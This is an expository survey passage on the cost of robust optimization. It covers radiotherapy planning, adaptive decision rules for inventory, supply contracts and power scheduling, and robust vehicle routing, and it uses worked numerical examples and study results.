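Robust optimization also reduced doses to healthy organs in photon studies. In *Effectiveness of robust optimization against geometric uncertainties in TomoHelical planning*, robust plans for ten prostate patients reduced high doses to the rectum and medium to high doses to the bladder, both with and without setup errors.

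Yamauchi, Tomita and Ishikura (2025), in *A robust planning approach for respiratory motion in accelerated partial breast irradiation*, compared a 5 mm margin with minimax planning over 5 mm shifts for 16 patients with small breasts. When they moved each plan by 5 mm in six directions, 15 of the 96 shifted margin plans broke a limit on the target dose, compared with 3 of the shifted robust plans. The robust plans also gave equal or slightly lower doses to most organs. For example, 5.0% of the nearer lung received at least 30% of the prescribed dose under the robust plans and 5.3% under the margin plans.

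The margin plans did poorly because part of the margin lay outside the body. The planners left that part out when optimizing the dose, so too little radiation passed through the air next to the skin, and the target lost coverage when it moved there. The usual quality check would have favoured the margin plans, although the robust plans protected the clinical target better. The robust plans gave 95% of the prescribed dose to only 92.4% of the planning target inside the body, below the guideline's 95%.

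Minimax planning did much worse in a study of five prostate patients. In *Interval Analysis-Based Optimization*, Sevilla-Moreno, Puerta-Yepes and colleagues (2025) measured the price of robustness as the share of the bladder receiving at least 60 Gy and of the rectum receiving at least 40 Gy when the patient is perfectly positioned. They compared four plans, including an "interval plan" that penalized variation in the target dose across scenarios. The table gives their results for one patient.

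| Plan | Target robustly covered | Bladder over 60 Gy | Rectum over 40 Gy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 16% | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Margin | 46% | 15.6% | 13.7% |
| Minimax | 72% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| Interval | 52% | 11.4% | 13.1% |

Minimax planning increased the affected share of the bladder by 23.3 percentage points compared with the margin, which the article reports as 23.3%. The affected share was about 2.5 times as large.

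Much of this difference probably arises because the minimax plan had to cover larger errors. Its scenarios included shifts of 10 mm towards the front or back of the body, while the margin was only 7 mm at the front and 4 mm at the back, next to the rectum. But the interval method used the same scenarios as minimax planning. With a heavier penalty on variation, it robustly covered 79% of the target, more than the minimax plan, and kept both organ figures below 20%. The coverage measure somewhat favours the interval method, which directly optimizes the mean and standard deviation of the dose that the measure uses. Even so, the result suggests that part of the minimax plan's high price of robustness was avoidable.

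### Scenarios that worst-case planning neglects

Minimax planning can also protect a patient less than it could. Fredriksson and Bokrantz point out that it optimizes only for the worst scenario, which sometimes no plan can improve much. Suppose an organ lies so close to the tumour that one shift always leads to a penalty of 10. A plan with a penalty of 9 in every other scenario then scores the same as a plan with a penalty of 1 in those scenarios. The optimizer may even give up coverage in the easier scenarios to make a tiny improvement in the worst one.

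They demonstrated this with a simulated proton beam and an organ just to the left of the target. To cover the target when the beam shifted right, the high-dose region would have had to extend into the space the plan was meant to keep clear for the organ. A margin plan lost coverage of about 20% of the target in those scenarios but maintained it in the others. The minimax plan also had poor coverage when the beam shifted up or down, although extending the high-dose region for those shifts would not have caused the same conflict.

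Fredriksson and Bokrantz chose their examples to show these differences, and the methods give identical plans when the scenarios do not conflict. But tumours often lie next to sensitive organs.

The simplest remedy is to remove the hopeless scenarios from the list. The planner then accepts that the plan does not cover certain errors and gets proper protection against the rest. Fredriksson and Bokrantz also propose adding up the penalties from all scenarios instead of taking the maximum, so that improving an easy scenario always lowers the total. They divide each voxel's penalty by the number of scenarios in which the target covers the same point in space. The total exactly equals the penalty from an ordinary margin if the dose cloud is fixed, and if it is not, the method uses the recalculated dose for each scenario, which a margin cannot do.

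Another approach lets the planner decide how much protection to have. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* (2026) describes a method in which the planner can ask for a plan that covers, for example, 50% of scenarios, and weigh that share against the doses to the tumour and organs.

Cristoforetti, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Trading robustness*, treat variation in the tumour dose as one more quantity to trade off. They tested this on proton plans for one lung cancer patient. They called a plan robust if at least 95% of the target received at least 95% of the prescribed dose in 90% of the scenarios. The minimax plan and a plan with a milder penalty on variation both achieved this coverage in all 100 test scenarios, but the milder penalty delivered less dose to the lung. A still weaker penalty reduced the lung dose further, but achieved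 the coverage in only 63% of the scenarios.

The order of priorities also mattered. Cristoforetti and colleagues first optimized the doses to the tumour and organs, then reduced variation as far as those doses allowed. This raised the share of scenarios that passed from 80% to 89% with no major change in the dose distribution. Giving first priority to low variation in the target raised the share to 100% but increased the doses to the organs at risk.

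## Supply contracts and power scheduling when later decisions can adapt

An antenna designer has to make every decision before learning the true data, but a shopkeeper can wait to see this month's sales before placing next month's order. Decisions that can wait like this are called recourse, and a model that leaves them out overstates the price of robustness.

### A shop that orders twice

Suppose a shop sells one product for two months. The best estimate of demand is 100 units a month, but demand in either month could be anywhere from 80 to 120. Each unit costs $10, and each unit left at the end of a month costs another $1 to store. Orders arrive at the start of the month, the shop must never run out, and anything left after the second month is worthless.

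The nominal plan is to order 100 units each month, for $2,000. If the shop has to fix both orders in advance and never run out, it must order 120 units each month, since demand could be 120 both times. If the second order can wait until the first month's sales are known, the shop still starts with 120 units, but then it only has to replace what it sold to bring its stock back up to 120.

| Plan | Cost at forecast demand | Highest possible cost |
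| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | $2,000 | runs out |
| Both orders fixed | $2,460 | $2,520 |
| Second order adapts | $2,240 | $2,440 |
| Hindsight | $2,000 | $2,400 |

For the same uncertainty and required safety, the price of robustness is 23% when the orders are fixed and 12% when the second order can adapt.

The difference grows with the number of months. Each month of fixed orders can add 40 unsold units, so the shop could have 480 after a year, while a shop that tops up its stock every month never has more than 40 left over. If the storeroom holds only 100 units, no fixed plan is feasible beyond the second month, so the price of robustness for fixed orders is undefined.

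### Rules in place of fixed decisions

Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), in *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, extended robust optimization to problems of this kind. With x for the decisions that the planner must make now, y for those that can wait, and a for the uncertain data, the two-stage version is

minimize over x the maximum over a ∈ U of the minimum over y of f(x, y, a),

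where x and y together must satisfy the constraints for the data a. With more than two stages, each decision may depend only on the data observed before it.

There is no general limit to how much adaptation can reduce the optimal value of a minimization problem. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* gives an example with two variables and one uncertain number between 0 and ρ, where ρ is less than 1. If both variables are fixed, the optimal value is at least 2/(1 − ρ), which is 20 at ρ = 0.9 and 200 at ρ = 0.99. If one of them can adapt, the optimal value is at most 4 for every such ρ.

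The planner now has to find a function that gives the right decision for every possible history. If demand can take ten values each month, the planner needs an order for month 12 for each of 100 billion histories. Restricting the search to smooth functions does not help much, since a general polynomial of degree 10 in 20 variables has about 30 million coefficients. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last period, can find the best policy for a warehouse with one product, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of products. According to the same lecture, four products are already too many.

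Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore restricted the search to affine decision rules, in which a later decision is a constant plus a weighted sum of the data observed so far. For a shop with orders wₜ and demands dₛ, the rule is

wₜ = pₜ + Σ qₜₛdₛ, summed over the months s before t.

The computer calculates the numbers pₜ and qₜₛ in advance, and these determine each order as sales come in. The shop's top-up rule has this form, with p₂ = 0 and q₂₁ = 1.

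To see why this makes the problem manageable, take the condition that stock must not run out by the end of month t. Stock is the starting stock x₀ plus all orders minus all demands. Substituting the rule and collecting the terms for each month's demand gives

x₀ + Σ pₛ + Σ rₛdₛ ≥ 0, where rₛ = qₛ₊₁,ₛ + … + qₜₛ − 1

and both sums run over months 1 to t. The number rₛ is −1 if no later order responds to the demand in month s, and 0 if later orders have replaced all of it. If each demand can differ from its estimate d̂ₛ by up to δₛ, the worst case is

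x₀ + Σ pₛ + Σ rₛd̂ₛ − Σ δₛ|rₛ| ≥ 0.

This is the interval protection used for the antenna, with the rule's coefficients as the decisions, so the problem is again a linear program. The saving comes from a smaller buffer. With fixed orders, every rₛ is −1 and the buffer grows by 20 units each month, whereas with the top-up rule only the latest month's rₛ is −1 and the buffer stays at 20.

The substitution works because the later decisions have known coefficients, a condition called fixed recourse. If an uncertain number multiplied an order that itself depended on uncertain demand, the constraint would contain products of uncertain numbers, and the problem could become intractable. With an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, however, affine rules for linear programs remain computable even without fixed recourse.

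Affine rules need many coefficients, such as 300 for one factory's orders over 24 periods. Lu and Sturt (2022) proved in *On the Sparsity of Optimal Linear Decision Rules* that the class of production problems in the 2004 article always has an optimal affine rule whose number of nonzero coefficients grows only in proportion to the number of periods.

### Three factories and one warehouse

The 2004 article tested affine rules on a company with three factories and one warehouse over 24 periods. Forecast demand varies seasonally between 500 and 1,500 units per period, and actual demand can be 20% higher or lower. The warehouse must always hold between 500 and 2,000 units. Producing a unit costs 1.5 times as much at the second factory as at the first, and twice as much at the third as at the first.

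No fixed production plan is feasible. Forecast demand over the first four periods is about 4,730 units, so actual demand could vary over a range of about 1,890 units, while the warehouse can absorb a range of only 1,500. To remain feasible for all 24 periods, a fixed plan would need forecasts accurate to about 3%.

The table compares the affine rule with the cheapest production plan when demand is known in advance. The costs of that plan (the hindsight costs) are calculated directly for the two demand patterns.

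| Plan | Demand as forecast | Demand 20% above forecast throughout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | infeasible | infeasible |
| Affine rule | 35,077 | at most 44,273 |
| Hindsight | about 33,800 | about 44,200 |

The price of robustness is about 4% when demand matches the forecast. The affine rule's guaranteed cost of 44,273 is 31% above the nominal optimum, but nearly all of that gap comes from higher demand. Even a company that knew demand would be 20% above forecast throughout would have to spend about 44,200, so no policy could guarantee a cost more than 0.2% below the affine rule's.

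*Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* covers 768 randomly generated problems with a single product, ten periods and demand uncertainty of 10% to 50%. The problems were simple enough for dynamic programming to find the best adaptive policy, and the affine rule guaranteed the same cost as that policy in all 768. Fixed orders did equally well in 38% of the problems, were infeasible in 15%, and at least doubled the guaranteed cost in another 25%.

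These results are very informative about single-product warehouses with strict stock limits, where fixed orders quickly cause problems. The tests excluded problems that no policy could solve and compared only guaranteed costs, not average ones.

### Contracts that commit a retailer in advance

A supplier may want to know a retailer's orders long before the season starts. Ben-Tal, Golany, Nemirovski and Vial (2005) studied contracts under which the retailer commits in advance to an order for every period. The retailer can adjust its actual orders in response to sales, but pays a penalty for deviating from the original commitments. It also pays for storage and unmet demand.

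In one case with 12 periods, the guaranteed cost was about 11% higher with fixed orders than with an affine rule when demand could be 10% off, about 27% higher when it could be 30% off, and almost 50% higher when it could be 70% off. The affine rule nearly always guaranteed as low a cost as any adaptive policy could.

Fixed orders were feasible here because the retailer could pay for shortages and surpluses instead of having to prevent them. Recourse therefore lowered the cost, whereas the factory problem had no feasible plan without it. Flexibility can also cost money, because the contract penalizes deviations from the commitments. If the penalty is high enough, the retailer will keep to the commitments even when sales differ from what was expected, and the adaptive plan becomes a fixed one.

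Löffel and colleagues (2026), in *Decision support for sales and operations planning under asymmetric power*, studied an agrochemical producer whose sales and supply chain departments agree each year on guaranteed supply volumes, within a limit on the money tied up in stock. They used affine rules to represent how far the company could still change its plans during the year. On the company's data, the method saved up to 32% compared with current practice. That figure is not a price of robustness, since current practice was not a nominal optimum, and some of the saving may come from planning more systematically.

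### Power stations that need a day's notice

A grid operator can adjust the output of a running power station within minutes, as in chance-constrained dispatch, but some stations need hours to start. The operator therefore decides a day ahead which stations will run and sets their exact output later. The usual protection is a reserve rule, under which the operator schedules enough stations to meet the forecast demand plus a set amount of spare capacity.

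Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues (2013) compared this rule with adaptive robust scheduling on the ISO New England grid, which has 312 generating units. Their model chooses which units to run so that outputs can be adjusted to meet any pattern of demand in a budgeted uncertainty set, within the limits of the lines and units. It minimizes the start-up and running costs plus the worst-case cost of producing power.

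In simulations, the robust schedules cost up to a few percent less on average than those based on the reserve rule, and the standard deviation of their costs was several times smaller. A reserve rule specifies only the amount of spare capacity, which may be behind a line that is already full, whereas the robust model checks whether the power can reach customers.

The reserve rule is itself a form of protection, so the lower average cost is not a negative price of robustness in the sense of the loading example. The saving also depends on the simulation's penalty for unmet demand. Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues set this penalty high, so avoiding a few shortages could offset many hours of extra running costs. With a lower penalty, the average saving would shrink and might disappear.

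The model also slightly overstates how well the operator can adapt, because the outputs for all 24 hours are set as if the operator already knew the whole day's demand. A real operator at noon does not know the evening peak, and a station that can raise its output only slowly may have to start before the peak is certain. The shop would make the same mistake if it assumed it would know both months' demand before placing its second order.

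### A column with fixed or adjustable settings

Schwientek and colleagues measured the value of recourse in the design of a distillation column. The builder has to fix the column's size and heat exchangers, while the operator can adjust the heating and the reflux ratio (the amount of condensed vapour returned to the column relative to the amount drawn off). They considered only 28 scenarios, so they could give each one its own operating settings and did not need a decision rule. The table compares their adjustable design with one whose settings are the same in every scenario.

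| Design | Lowest running cost | Lowest building cost | Reflux ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 0.902 | 0.339 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Adjustable robust | 0.945 | 0.387 | 0.63 to 0.83 |
| Fixed-setting robust | 1.253 | 0.504 | 1.27 to 1.71 |

The running cost of each robust design is its cost in the worst scenario. For the design with fixed settings, the lowest running cost is 39% above the nominal one, and the lowest building cost is 49% above. For the adjustable design, the increases are 5% and 14%.

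The reflux ratios help explain the difference. A column with fixed settings has to be set for the most difficult mixture, so it sends about twice as much liquid back through the column even when the mixture is easy. This takes more heat and a wider column. The fixed-setting columns are 1.26 to 1.37 metres in diameter, compared with 0.96 to 1.01 metres for the nominal ones. The adjustable columns fall in between, at 1.07 to 1.13 metres, because the operator can use the higher reflux only for difficult mixtures.

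The adjustable figures assume that the operator knows which scenario has occurred. This is reasonable for the load, which the operator can measure. But one of the three uncertain numbers describes how the two liquids interact, and the operator would have to infer it from the column's behaviour. The true price of robustness is probably between the figures for the two robust designs, and closer to the adjustable one if the output's purity is easy to monitor.

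### When adaptation does not improve the guarantee

Recourse sometimes doesn't improve the worst-case result, just as hindsight didn't in the loading example. The condition is essentially the same in both cases, that each constraint of a linear program has its own uncertain data, which vary independently of the data in the other constraints. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* proves that fixed decisions then guarantee the same cost as fully adaptive ones, provided that the sets of possible data and possible decisions are convex and bounded.

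This is because all the constraints can then take their worst values together, and a plan that works in that case works in every other. In a stock problem, the condition fails because one month's demand affects the stock in all later months. High demand in January brings the shop closer to running out in March and further from overfilling its storeroom. A fixed plan has to guard against both outcomes, even though the same January demand cannot cause both.

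Bertsimas and Vineet Goyal (2010) bounded the loss from fixed decisions in two-stage problems where the uncertain numbers are requirements, such as demands, that the decisions only have to cover. If the uncertainty set is symmetric around its centre, the best fixed plan costs at most twice what the best adaptive policy can guarantee.

The proof relies on the fact that no requirement can be negative, so by symmetry none can be more than twice its central value. A planner can therefore take the cheapest plan for the central values and double every decision. The doubled plan covers every case and costs twice as much as the central plan, which costs no more than the adaptive policy's worst case.

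A warehouse with a maximum stock does not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because doubling the orders would overfill it. The random stock problems therefore do not contradict the theorem, even though fixed orders in them could be infeasible or more than ten times as expensive.

### How good affine rules are

Bertsimas, Dan Iancu and Pablo Parrilo later explained the perfect score of affine rules in the 768 stock problems. As *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* reports, they proved that affine rules give the lowest possible guaranteed cost if

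- a single number, such as the stock of one product, describes the state of the system,
- the uncertainty set is a box,
- the cost of orders is linear and the cost of holding or lacking stock is convex,
- and the only limits on orders are a minimum and a maximum for each period.

The lecture calls the theorem remarkable but fragile. The theorem does not extend to problems with several products or with a limit on total orders over the year. The factory problem has such a limit for each factory, so the theorem does not cover it. Even so, the affine rule came within 0.2% of the best possible guarantee on that problem.

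Affine rules do less well when a decision must change in the same direction whether an uncertain quantity is unusually high or unusually low. For example, a river authority may need extra staff in both cases. An affine rule that adds staff as the river rises must remove them as it falls, so the best affine rule may be to keep the extra staff all the time. In a small mathematical example from the lecture, where the uncertainty set is a disc, the affine rule guarantees a cost of 2, no better than a fixed plan, while the best rule guarantees 1.79. Allowing separate weights for upward and downward deviations closes the gap.

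The possible losses are much larger in theory. In *On the Power and Limitations of Affine Policies in Two-Stage Adaptive Optimization* (2012), Bertsimas and Goyal constructed covering problems with m requirements in which the affine rule's guaranteed cost exceeds the best possible one by a factor that grows almost as fast as √m. If no coefficient or decision can be negative, the factor never grows faster than √m. With 100 requirements, √m is 10. They also proved that affine rules are optimal when the uncertainty set is a simplex, a shape with one more corner than it has dimensions, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. An affine function can take any chosen values at those corners, so it can match the best policy there.

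Omar El Housni and Goyal later proved a much better bound for budgeted sets. In the same kind of covering problem, the factor grows at most in proportion to log m/log log m. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can have a guarantee that grows more slowly.

The bounds allow a factor of 10, while the measured gaps are 0.2% or zero, because the bounds cover the worst possible problem and the experiments sample problems that planners might have. Theorists have also shown that, for many common distributions, affine rules come close to the optimum with high probability in large covering problems with independently drawn coefficients. Independence matters because other random problems with a more deliberate structure produce gaps on the order of √m.

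So the good measurements are convincing for the kinds of problem they come from, mostly stocks of one product, but they are weaker evidence for a network with an unusual structure. A planner can often check the affine rule directly, as in the factory problem, by computing the hindsight cost for a few bad scenarios. No policy can guarantee a cost below the highest of these, so if the affine rule's guaranteed cost is close to it, no other policy can improve the guarantee by much.

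### Plans with the same guarantee and different ordinary costs

Several plans may have the same guaranteed worst-case cost but different costs in other cases. If storage in the two-month shop is free, fixed orders cost $2,400 whatever the demand. Topping up also costs $2,400 in the worst case, when demand in the first month is 120, but only $2,200 at forecast demand. A solver that compares only worst-case costs ranks the two plans equally.

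De Ruiter, Brekelmans and den Hertog (2015), in *The impact of the existence of multiple adjustable robust solutions*, found that the factory problem has multiple optimal robust plans with the same guaranteed cost. These plans' average costs differ by up to 21.9%, and their costs for a single course of demand differ by up to 59.4%. The affine rule's 4% price of robustness at forecast demand therefore depends on choosing, among the rules with the best guarantee, the one that is cheapest at that demand. A solver could just as well have returned a much more expensive rule.

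This can distort comparisons between methods. De Ruiter and colleagues warn that an analyst who happens to get a poor adaptive plan may wrongly conclude that adaptation is useless. Fixed and adaptive plans with equal guarantees may still differ in average cost. Nonlinear rules can also have a much lower average cost than affine rules, even when the affine guarantee is optimal or nearly optimal.

In *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, Iancu and Trichakis (2014) describe a simple remedy for linear problems. The planner first solves the robust problem to find the guaranteed cost, then minimizes the cost in an ordinary scenario, such as the nominal one, without letting the guaranteed cost rise. The second solution can cost less in that scenario than the first.

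If the uncertainty affects only the costs and the ordinary scenario lies strictly inside the uncertainty set, the resulting plan is Pareto efficient: no other plan is at least as cheap in every scenario and cheaper in some. Suppose there were such a plan. Its cost minus the resulting plan's cost is a linear function of the data and is never positive. The difference is zero in the ordinary scenario, because the second step has already found the cheapest plan there. A linear function that reaches its maximum strictly inside a set is constant throughout the set. The two plans would then cost the same in every scenario, which contradicts the assumption.

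Planners can also avoid most of the problem by using a folding horizon, in which the company carries out only the first period's decisions, observes demand, and solves the optimization problem again for the remaining periods. De Ruiter and colleagues found that this made the differences between the robust plans negligible. Robustness may therefore cost a company that replans every period much less than a simulation of its original plan suggests.

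## Vehicle routes and stock plans under uncertain demand

A shop can adjust its order by a few units, but a delivery van either visits a customer or does not. Protecting a set of routes against uncertain demand may therefore add nothing to their cost up to some level of uncertainty and then suddenly add a lot.

In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, a company has a depot, a fleet of identical vehicles and a list of customers with known demands. Every customer must be on exactly one route, every route must start and end at the depot, and the total demand on a route must fit in one vehicle. The goal is usually to minimize total distance. In the robust version, the demands are uncertain, and each route must stay within capacity for every combination of demands in the uncertainty set.

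### Costs that rise in steps

Suppose a company has vans that hold 100 parcels each. Nine customers live in a village 20 km east of the depot and seven in a village 20 km west of it. Each is expected to order 10 parcels, and distances within a village are negligible. The nominal plan sends one van east with 90 parcels and another west with 70, for a total of 80 km. The table shows the shortest plan if every customer might order more than expected.

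| Largest increase in demand | Plan | Distance | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to 11% | one van per village | 80 km | 0% |
| 11% to 25% | western van also serves one eastern customer | 120 km | 50% |
| 25% to 43% | a second van goes east | 120 km | 50%, plus a van |
| 43% to 67% | a third van serves both villages | 160 km | 100%, plus a van |

Protecting against an 11% increase in demand adds no distance because the eastern van has room for ten more parcels. Just above 11%, the western van has to drive to the other village for one customer. At 25%, both vans are full and the company needs a third. The distance does not change at that point, so a price of robustness measured in kilometres leaves out the cost of the new van and its driver.

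The size of a step depends on where the customers live. If one of the nine eastern customers lived next to the depot instead, the western van could take over that customer, and protection up to 25% would add almost no distance.

### Checking a route against a budgeted demand set

Local search, a common way to solve routing problems, builds hundreds or thousands of candidate routes per second by moving customers between routes, so it needs a quick way to find each route's worst-case load. Subramanyam, Repoussis and Gounaris (2018), in *Robust optimization of a broad class of heterogeneous vehicle routing problems*, give formulas for this load under five kinds of uncertainty set. For a budgeted set, in which at most Γ customers order their maximum, the worst-case load is the route's total expected demand plus the Γ largest possible increases among its customers.

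If each customer in the example might order up to 12 parcels, the eastern van's worst-case load is 90 + 2Γ. This load fits in the van as long as Γ is at most 5. At Γ = 6, the price of robustness jumps from 0% to 50%, whereas in Bertsimas and Sim's knapsack problem it rose almost evenly with Γ.

The budget can also relax the worst case less than it seems to. Subramanyam and colleagues let 20% of all customers order up to 10% more than expected. With 100 customers, the budget Γ is 20, so the vehicle on any route with 20 or fewer stops must have enough capacity even if every customer on the route orders the maximum.

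Another of their uncertainty sets limits the total demand in each quadrant of the map. Each customer's demand can be 10% higher or lower than expected, but a quadrant's total can be at most 5% higher. By their formula, this limit lowers a route's worst-case demand only if the route serves more than 75% of the expected demand in some quadrant. Otherwise, all customers on the route can order 10% more while others in the quadrant order less, which keeps the total within the limit.

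Subramanyam and colleagues increased every vehicle's capacity by 10% because several of their test problems otherwise had no robust solution. Any plan that fitted the original vehicles therefore fits the larger ones even if all demands rise by 10%. This means that protection in these tests can never cost more than the larger vehicles save, and it may cost much more for a company that has to keep its existing fleet.

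A small price of robustness is also hard to measure in large routing problems, because the best plan is often unknown. Subramanyam and colleagues could prove only that their nominal plans were within 5.9% of the optimum on average, and their robust plans within 6.7% to 8.9%. They believe the plans are much closer to the optimum than that, but a price of 2% or 3% is smaller than the gaps they could prove.

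### Tight fleets and spare capacity

Sungur, Ordóñez and Dessouky (2008), in *A robust optimization approach for the capacitated vehicle routing problem*, compared robust routes with nominal ones on 74 standard test problems with 15 to 100 customers. They let demands rise by up to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% and drew five random demand scenarios for each level. They calculated how much demand the nominal routes could leave unmet in the worst case. The medians in the table cover the problems they solved.

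| Largest increase | Solved | No feasible plan | Median price | Highest price | Median unmet demand avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 43 | 2 | 0% | 14.9% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 32 | 22 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 15% | 22 | 40 | 3.8% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 13 | 58 | 5.4% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

The remaining problems ran into a time limit of one hour.

The medians understate the price of protection because they leave out the problems with no feasible plan. The number of vehicles was fixed, and expected demand filled between 81% and 99% of the fleet's capacity. In all 13 problems with a solution at 20%, it filled only 81% to 88%. The median price in those 13 problems rose from 0% to 1.5%, 3.2% and 5.4% as the increases grew.

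The steps are clearer in individual problems. In one, the price of robustness was zero for increases of up to 15%, and no plan was feasible at 20%. In another, the price was already 14.9% at an increase of 5%, and no plan was feasible at 10%.

Protection against 5% increases in demand added no distance, to the nearest 0.1%, in 34 of the 43 solved problems. In 30 of those 34, the nominal routes could have left some demand unmet even though safer routes of almost the same length existed, because the nominal problem does not account for demand increases.

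Sungur and colleagues then generated problems with four vehicles and 49 customers to see how geography affects the price of robustness. Each customer expected 100 units, and a vehicle could hold 1,500. In one family of problems, three clusters had 13 customers each and the fourth had 10. The price jumped when demand could rise by 20%, and it was highest when the clusters were far apart. If all 13 customers in a cluster order 15% more, they need 1,495 units, which still fit in one vehicle. At 20% more they need 1,560, so a second vehicle may have to drive to the cluster. The jump disappeared when about half of the customers were around the depot, because vehicles passing through this area could trade customers with little extra travel.

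### Protection against demands that cannot occur together

The prices of robustness in the 2008 study are probably higher than necessary. The uncertainty set contained only the five scenarios and mixtures of them, so a very high demand from one customer would usually come with more moderate demands from others. But in the model, a vehicle's running load is a fixed number that cannot differ between scenarios, so every customer's demand in the robust problem is set to the highest of its five values at once.

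Sungur and colleagues compared a robust plan with a much simpler method on a problem with 68 customers, each with an expected demand of 100, and four vehicles, each with a capacity of 2,100. Demand could rise by up to 15%. They found that planning for the expected demand while keeping 200 units free in each vehicle was cheaper than the robust plan and also left no demand unmet. Keeping 300 units free cost the same as the robust plan.

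The arithmetic explains both results. If the increases are evenly distributed, they average 7.5% in any one scenario, while the highest of five increases averages 12.5%. A route with 19 customers then needs about 2,040 units in a typical scenario, which fits, but about 2,140 in the robust model, which does not. A buffer of 200 allows 19 customers on a route, while a buffer of 300 allows 18, as the robust model typically does. The article nevertheless concludes that the robust solution is superior to such simple strategies. The buffer's drawback is that a planner has to find the right size by trial, and 100 units were too few.

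Gounaris, Wiesemann and Floudas, in *The Robust CVRP Under Demand Uncertainty*, give a small example of how it can help to model cases where high demand from one customer rules out high demand from another. Three vehicles, each with a capacity of 10, serve two large customers and two small ones. Each large customer may order from 0 to 10 units, but together they never order more than 10. The small customers order at most 1 unit each. All four customers are 10 km from the depot. Each large customer has a small customer 1 km away, the two large customers are 5 km apart, and all other pairs are 20 km apart.

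| What the planner knows | Which customers share a vehicle | Total distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The demands themselves | a large customer and its small neighbour | 61 km |
| The joint limit on the large customers | the two large customers | 65 km |
| Only each customer's own maximum | the two small customers | 80 km |

If the two large customers might both order 10 units, each needs its own vehicle, and the two small customers have to share the third even though they are far apart. A planner who knows about the joint limit on orders can put the large customers on one vehicle and save 15 km.

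### Routes that may occasionally overflow

A company may accept a small chance that demand on a route exceeds the vehicle's capacity. Gounaris and colleagues tested this with demands that could vary by up to 20% from the estimate, with a standard deviation of 4%. Compared with full protection, allowing each route a 5% chance of overflow shortened the routes by an average of 1.6%, and allowing a 20% chance shortened them by 5.2%. A nominal plan, which assumes that demand matches the estimate, is at least as short as any of these, so full protection made routes at least 5.5% longer on average than the nominal plan.

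Allowing a 1% chance of overflow saved nothing. This result probably stems more from the method than from the routes, because the constraint had to hold for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. For a route with ten equal customers and independent demands, a buffer of about 3% would normally keep the chance of overflow to 1%, while full protection would require a 20% buffer.

The savings also came in steps. In one problem with two vehicles, accepting a 5% chance of overflow cut the total distance from 212 to 195, and accepting 20% did not cut it any further.

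Dinh, Fukasawa and Luedtke (2017), in *Exact algorithms for the chance-constrained vehicle routing problem*, solved problems with up to 55 locations and allowed demands to be correlated. In ten problems with independent normal demands, doubling each customer's standard deviation from 7% to 13% of expected demand to 14% to 26% made the best known routes 3.5% to 8.4% longer, and four of the problems used an extra vehicle. In the ten problems with less uncertain demand, moderate correlations between neighbouring customers, all below 0.2, added up to 2% to the distance, and one problem used an extra vehicle.

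Dinh and colleagues also required the routes to be safe for every distribution in a set instead of just one. The routes then needed significantly more vehicles and were still 8.2% longer on average. If the set contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance, the buffer for a 5% chance of overflow grows from 1.64 to 4.36 standard deviations, so fewer customers fit on each route. *Recent Advances in Vehicle Routing with Stochastic Demands* (2023) describes underused vehicles and larger fleets as typical of robust routing.

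| Study | Protection | Compared with | Extra distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sungur and colleagues | increases of up to 10% | nominal plan | median 2.0% |
| Sungur and colleagues | increases of up to 20% | nominal plan | median 5.4% |
| Gounaris and colleagues | deviations of up to 20% | nominal plan | at least 5.5% on average |
| Dinh and colleagues | rare overflows, high uncertainty | same rule, half the uncertainty | 3.5% to 8.4%, sometimes an extra vehicle |
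| Dinh and colleagues | a set of distributions | one distribution | 8.2% on average, plus vehicles |

Only the first three rows give the price of robustness in the usual sense, and they are hard to compare. Sungur and colleagues kept the fleet fixed and excluded problems that had no solution. Their 20% is a range for random draws, so the average customer was protected against an increase of about 17%. The last two rows give the cost of moving from one level of protection to another. Only the first study reports how much unmet demand its robust plans avoided.

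### When a failed delivery costs more than protection

A driver whose van runs out of parcels can often return to the depot and reload. In the example with two villages, this adds 40 km. The nominal plan then averages 80 km plus 40 km times the chance of running out, so its average never exceeds the 120 km of the plan protected against a 20% increase. Protection is worthwhile only if failures have other costs, such as overtime or lost customers. If the eastern van runs out on one day in ten, those other costs must be at least as much per failure as the cost of driving 360 km for protection to be worthwhile.

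If a customer lives next to the depot, the protected plan is as short as the nominal one, and even a single failure makes the nominal plan more expensive than the protected one.

Sungur and colleagues compared robust routes with routes that allow a return to the depot, in problems with 12 customers. The two approaches had the same average cost when demand could rise by up to 5%, 10% or 15%. At 20%, the robust plan had to send vehicles between distant clusters, and allowing returns cost much less.

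Dinh and colleagues made a similar comparison on ten small problems. They limited the chance of overflow on each route to 5%, then counted the expected cost of return trips. The resulting plans cost about 1% more on average, and at most 3.4% more, than plans that minimized expected cost directly. But in three of the ten problems, the cheapest plan gave some vehicle more than a 15% chance of overflow, and in one the chance was 50%.

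Neither comparison includes the nominal plan. Florio, Hartl and Minner (2018), in *New Exact Algorithm and Solution Properties for the Vehicle Routing Problem*, found that planning for random demand and return trips gave solutions up to 10% better than planning for expected demand. The advantage was largest with many vehicles and few customers per route. If the protected plans also came within about 1% of the best on such problems, they would cost several percent less than the nominal plan, so the realized price of robustness would be negative. This is only a plausible guess, because the two studies used different test problems.

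Florio and colleagues also found an opposite case, where some plans became cheaper and used fewer routes when the expected demand on a route was allowed to exceed the vehicle's capacity. If reloading is cheap enough, planning a return trip from the start can lower the total cost.

### Stock plans with a budget of uncertainty

A shop can adjust its orders by a single unit, so stock plans do not have the same abrupt steps. The costs of too much and too little stock are also easier to compare. In 2006, Bertsimas and Aurélie Thiele showed that a robust stock plan with a budget of uncertainty is an ordinary stock plan for a slightly different demand. Unlike the affine ordering rules for supply contracts, the plan requires no special formula for reacting to sales.

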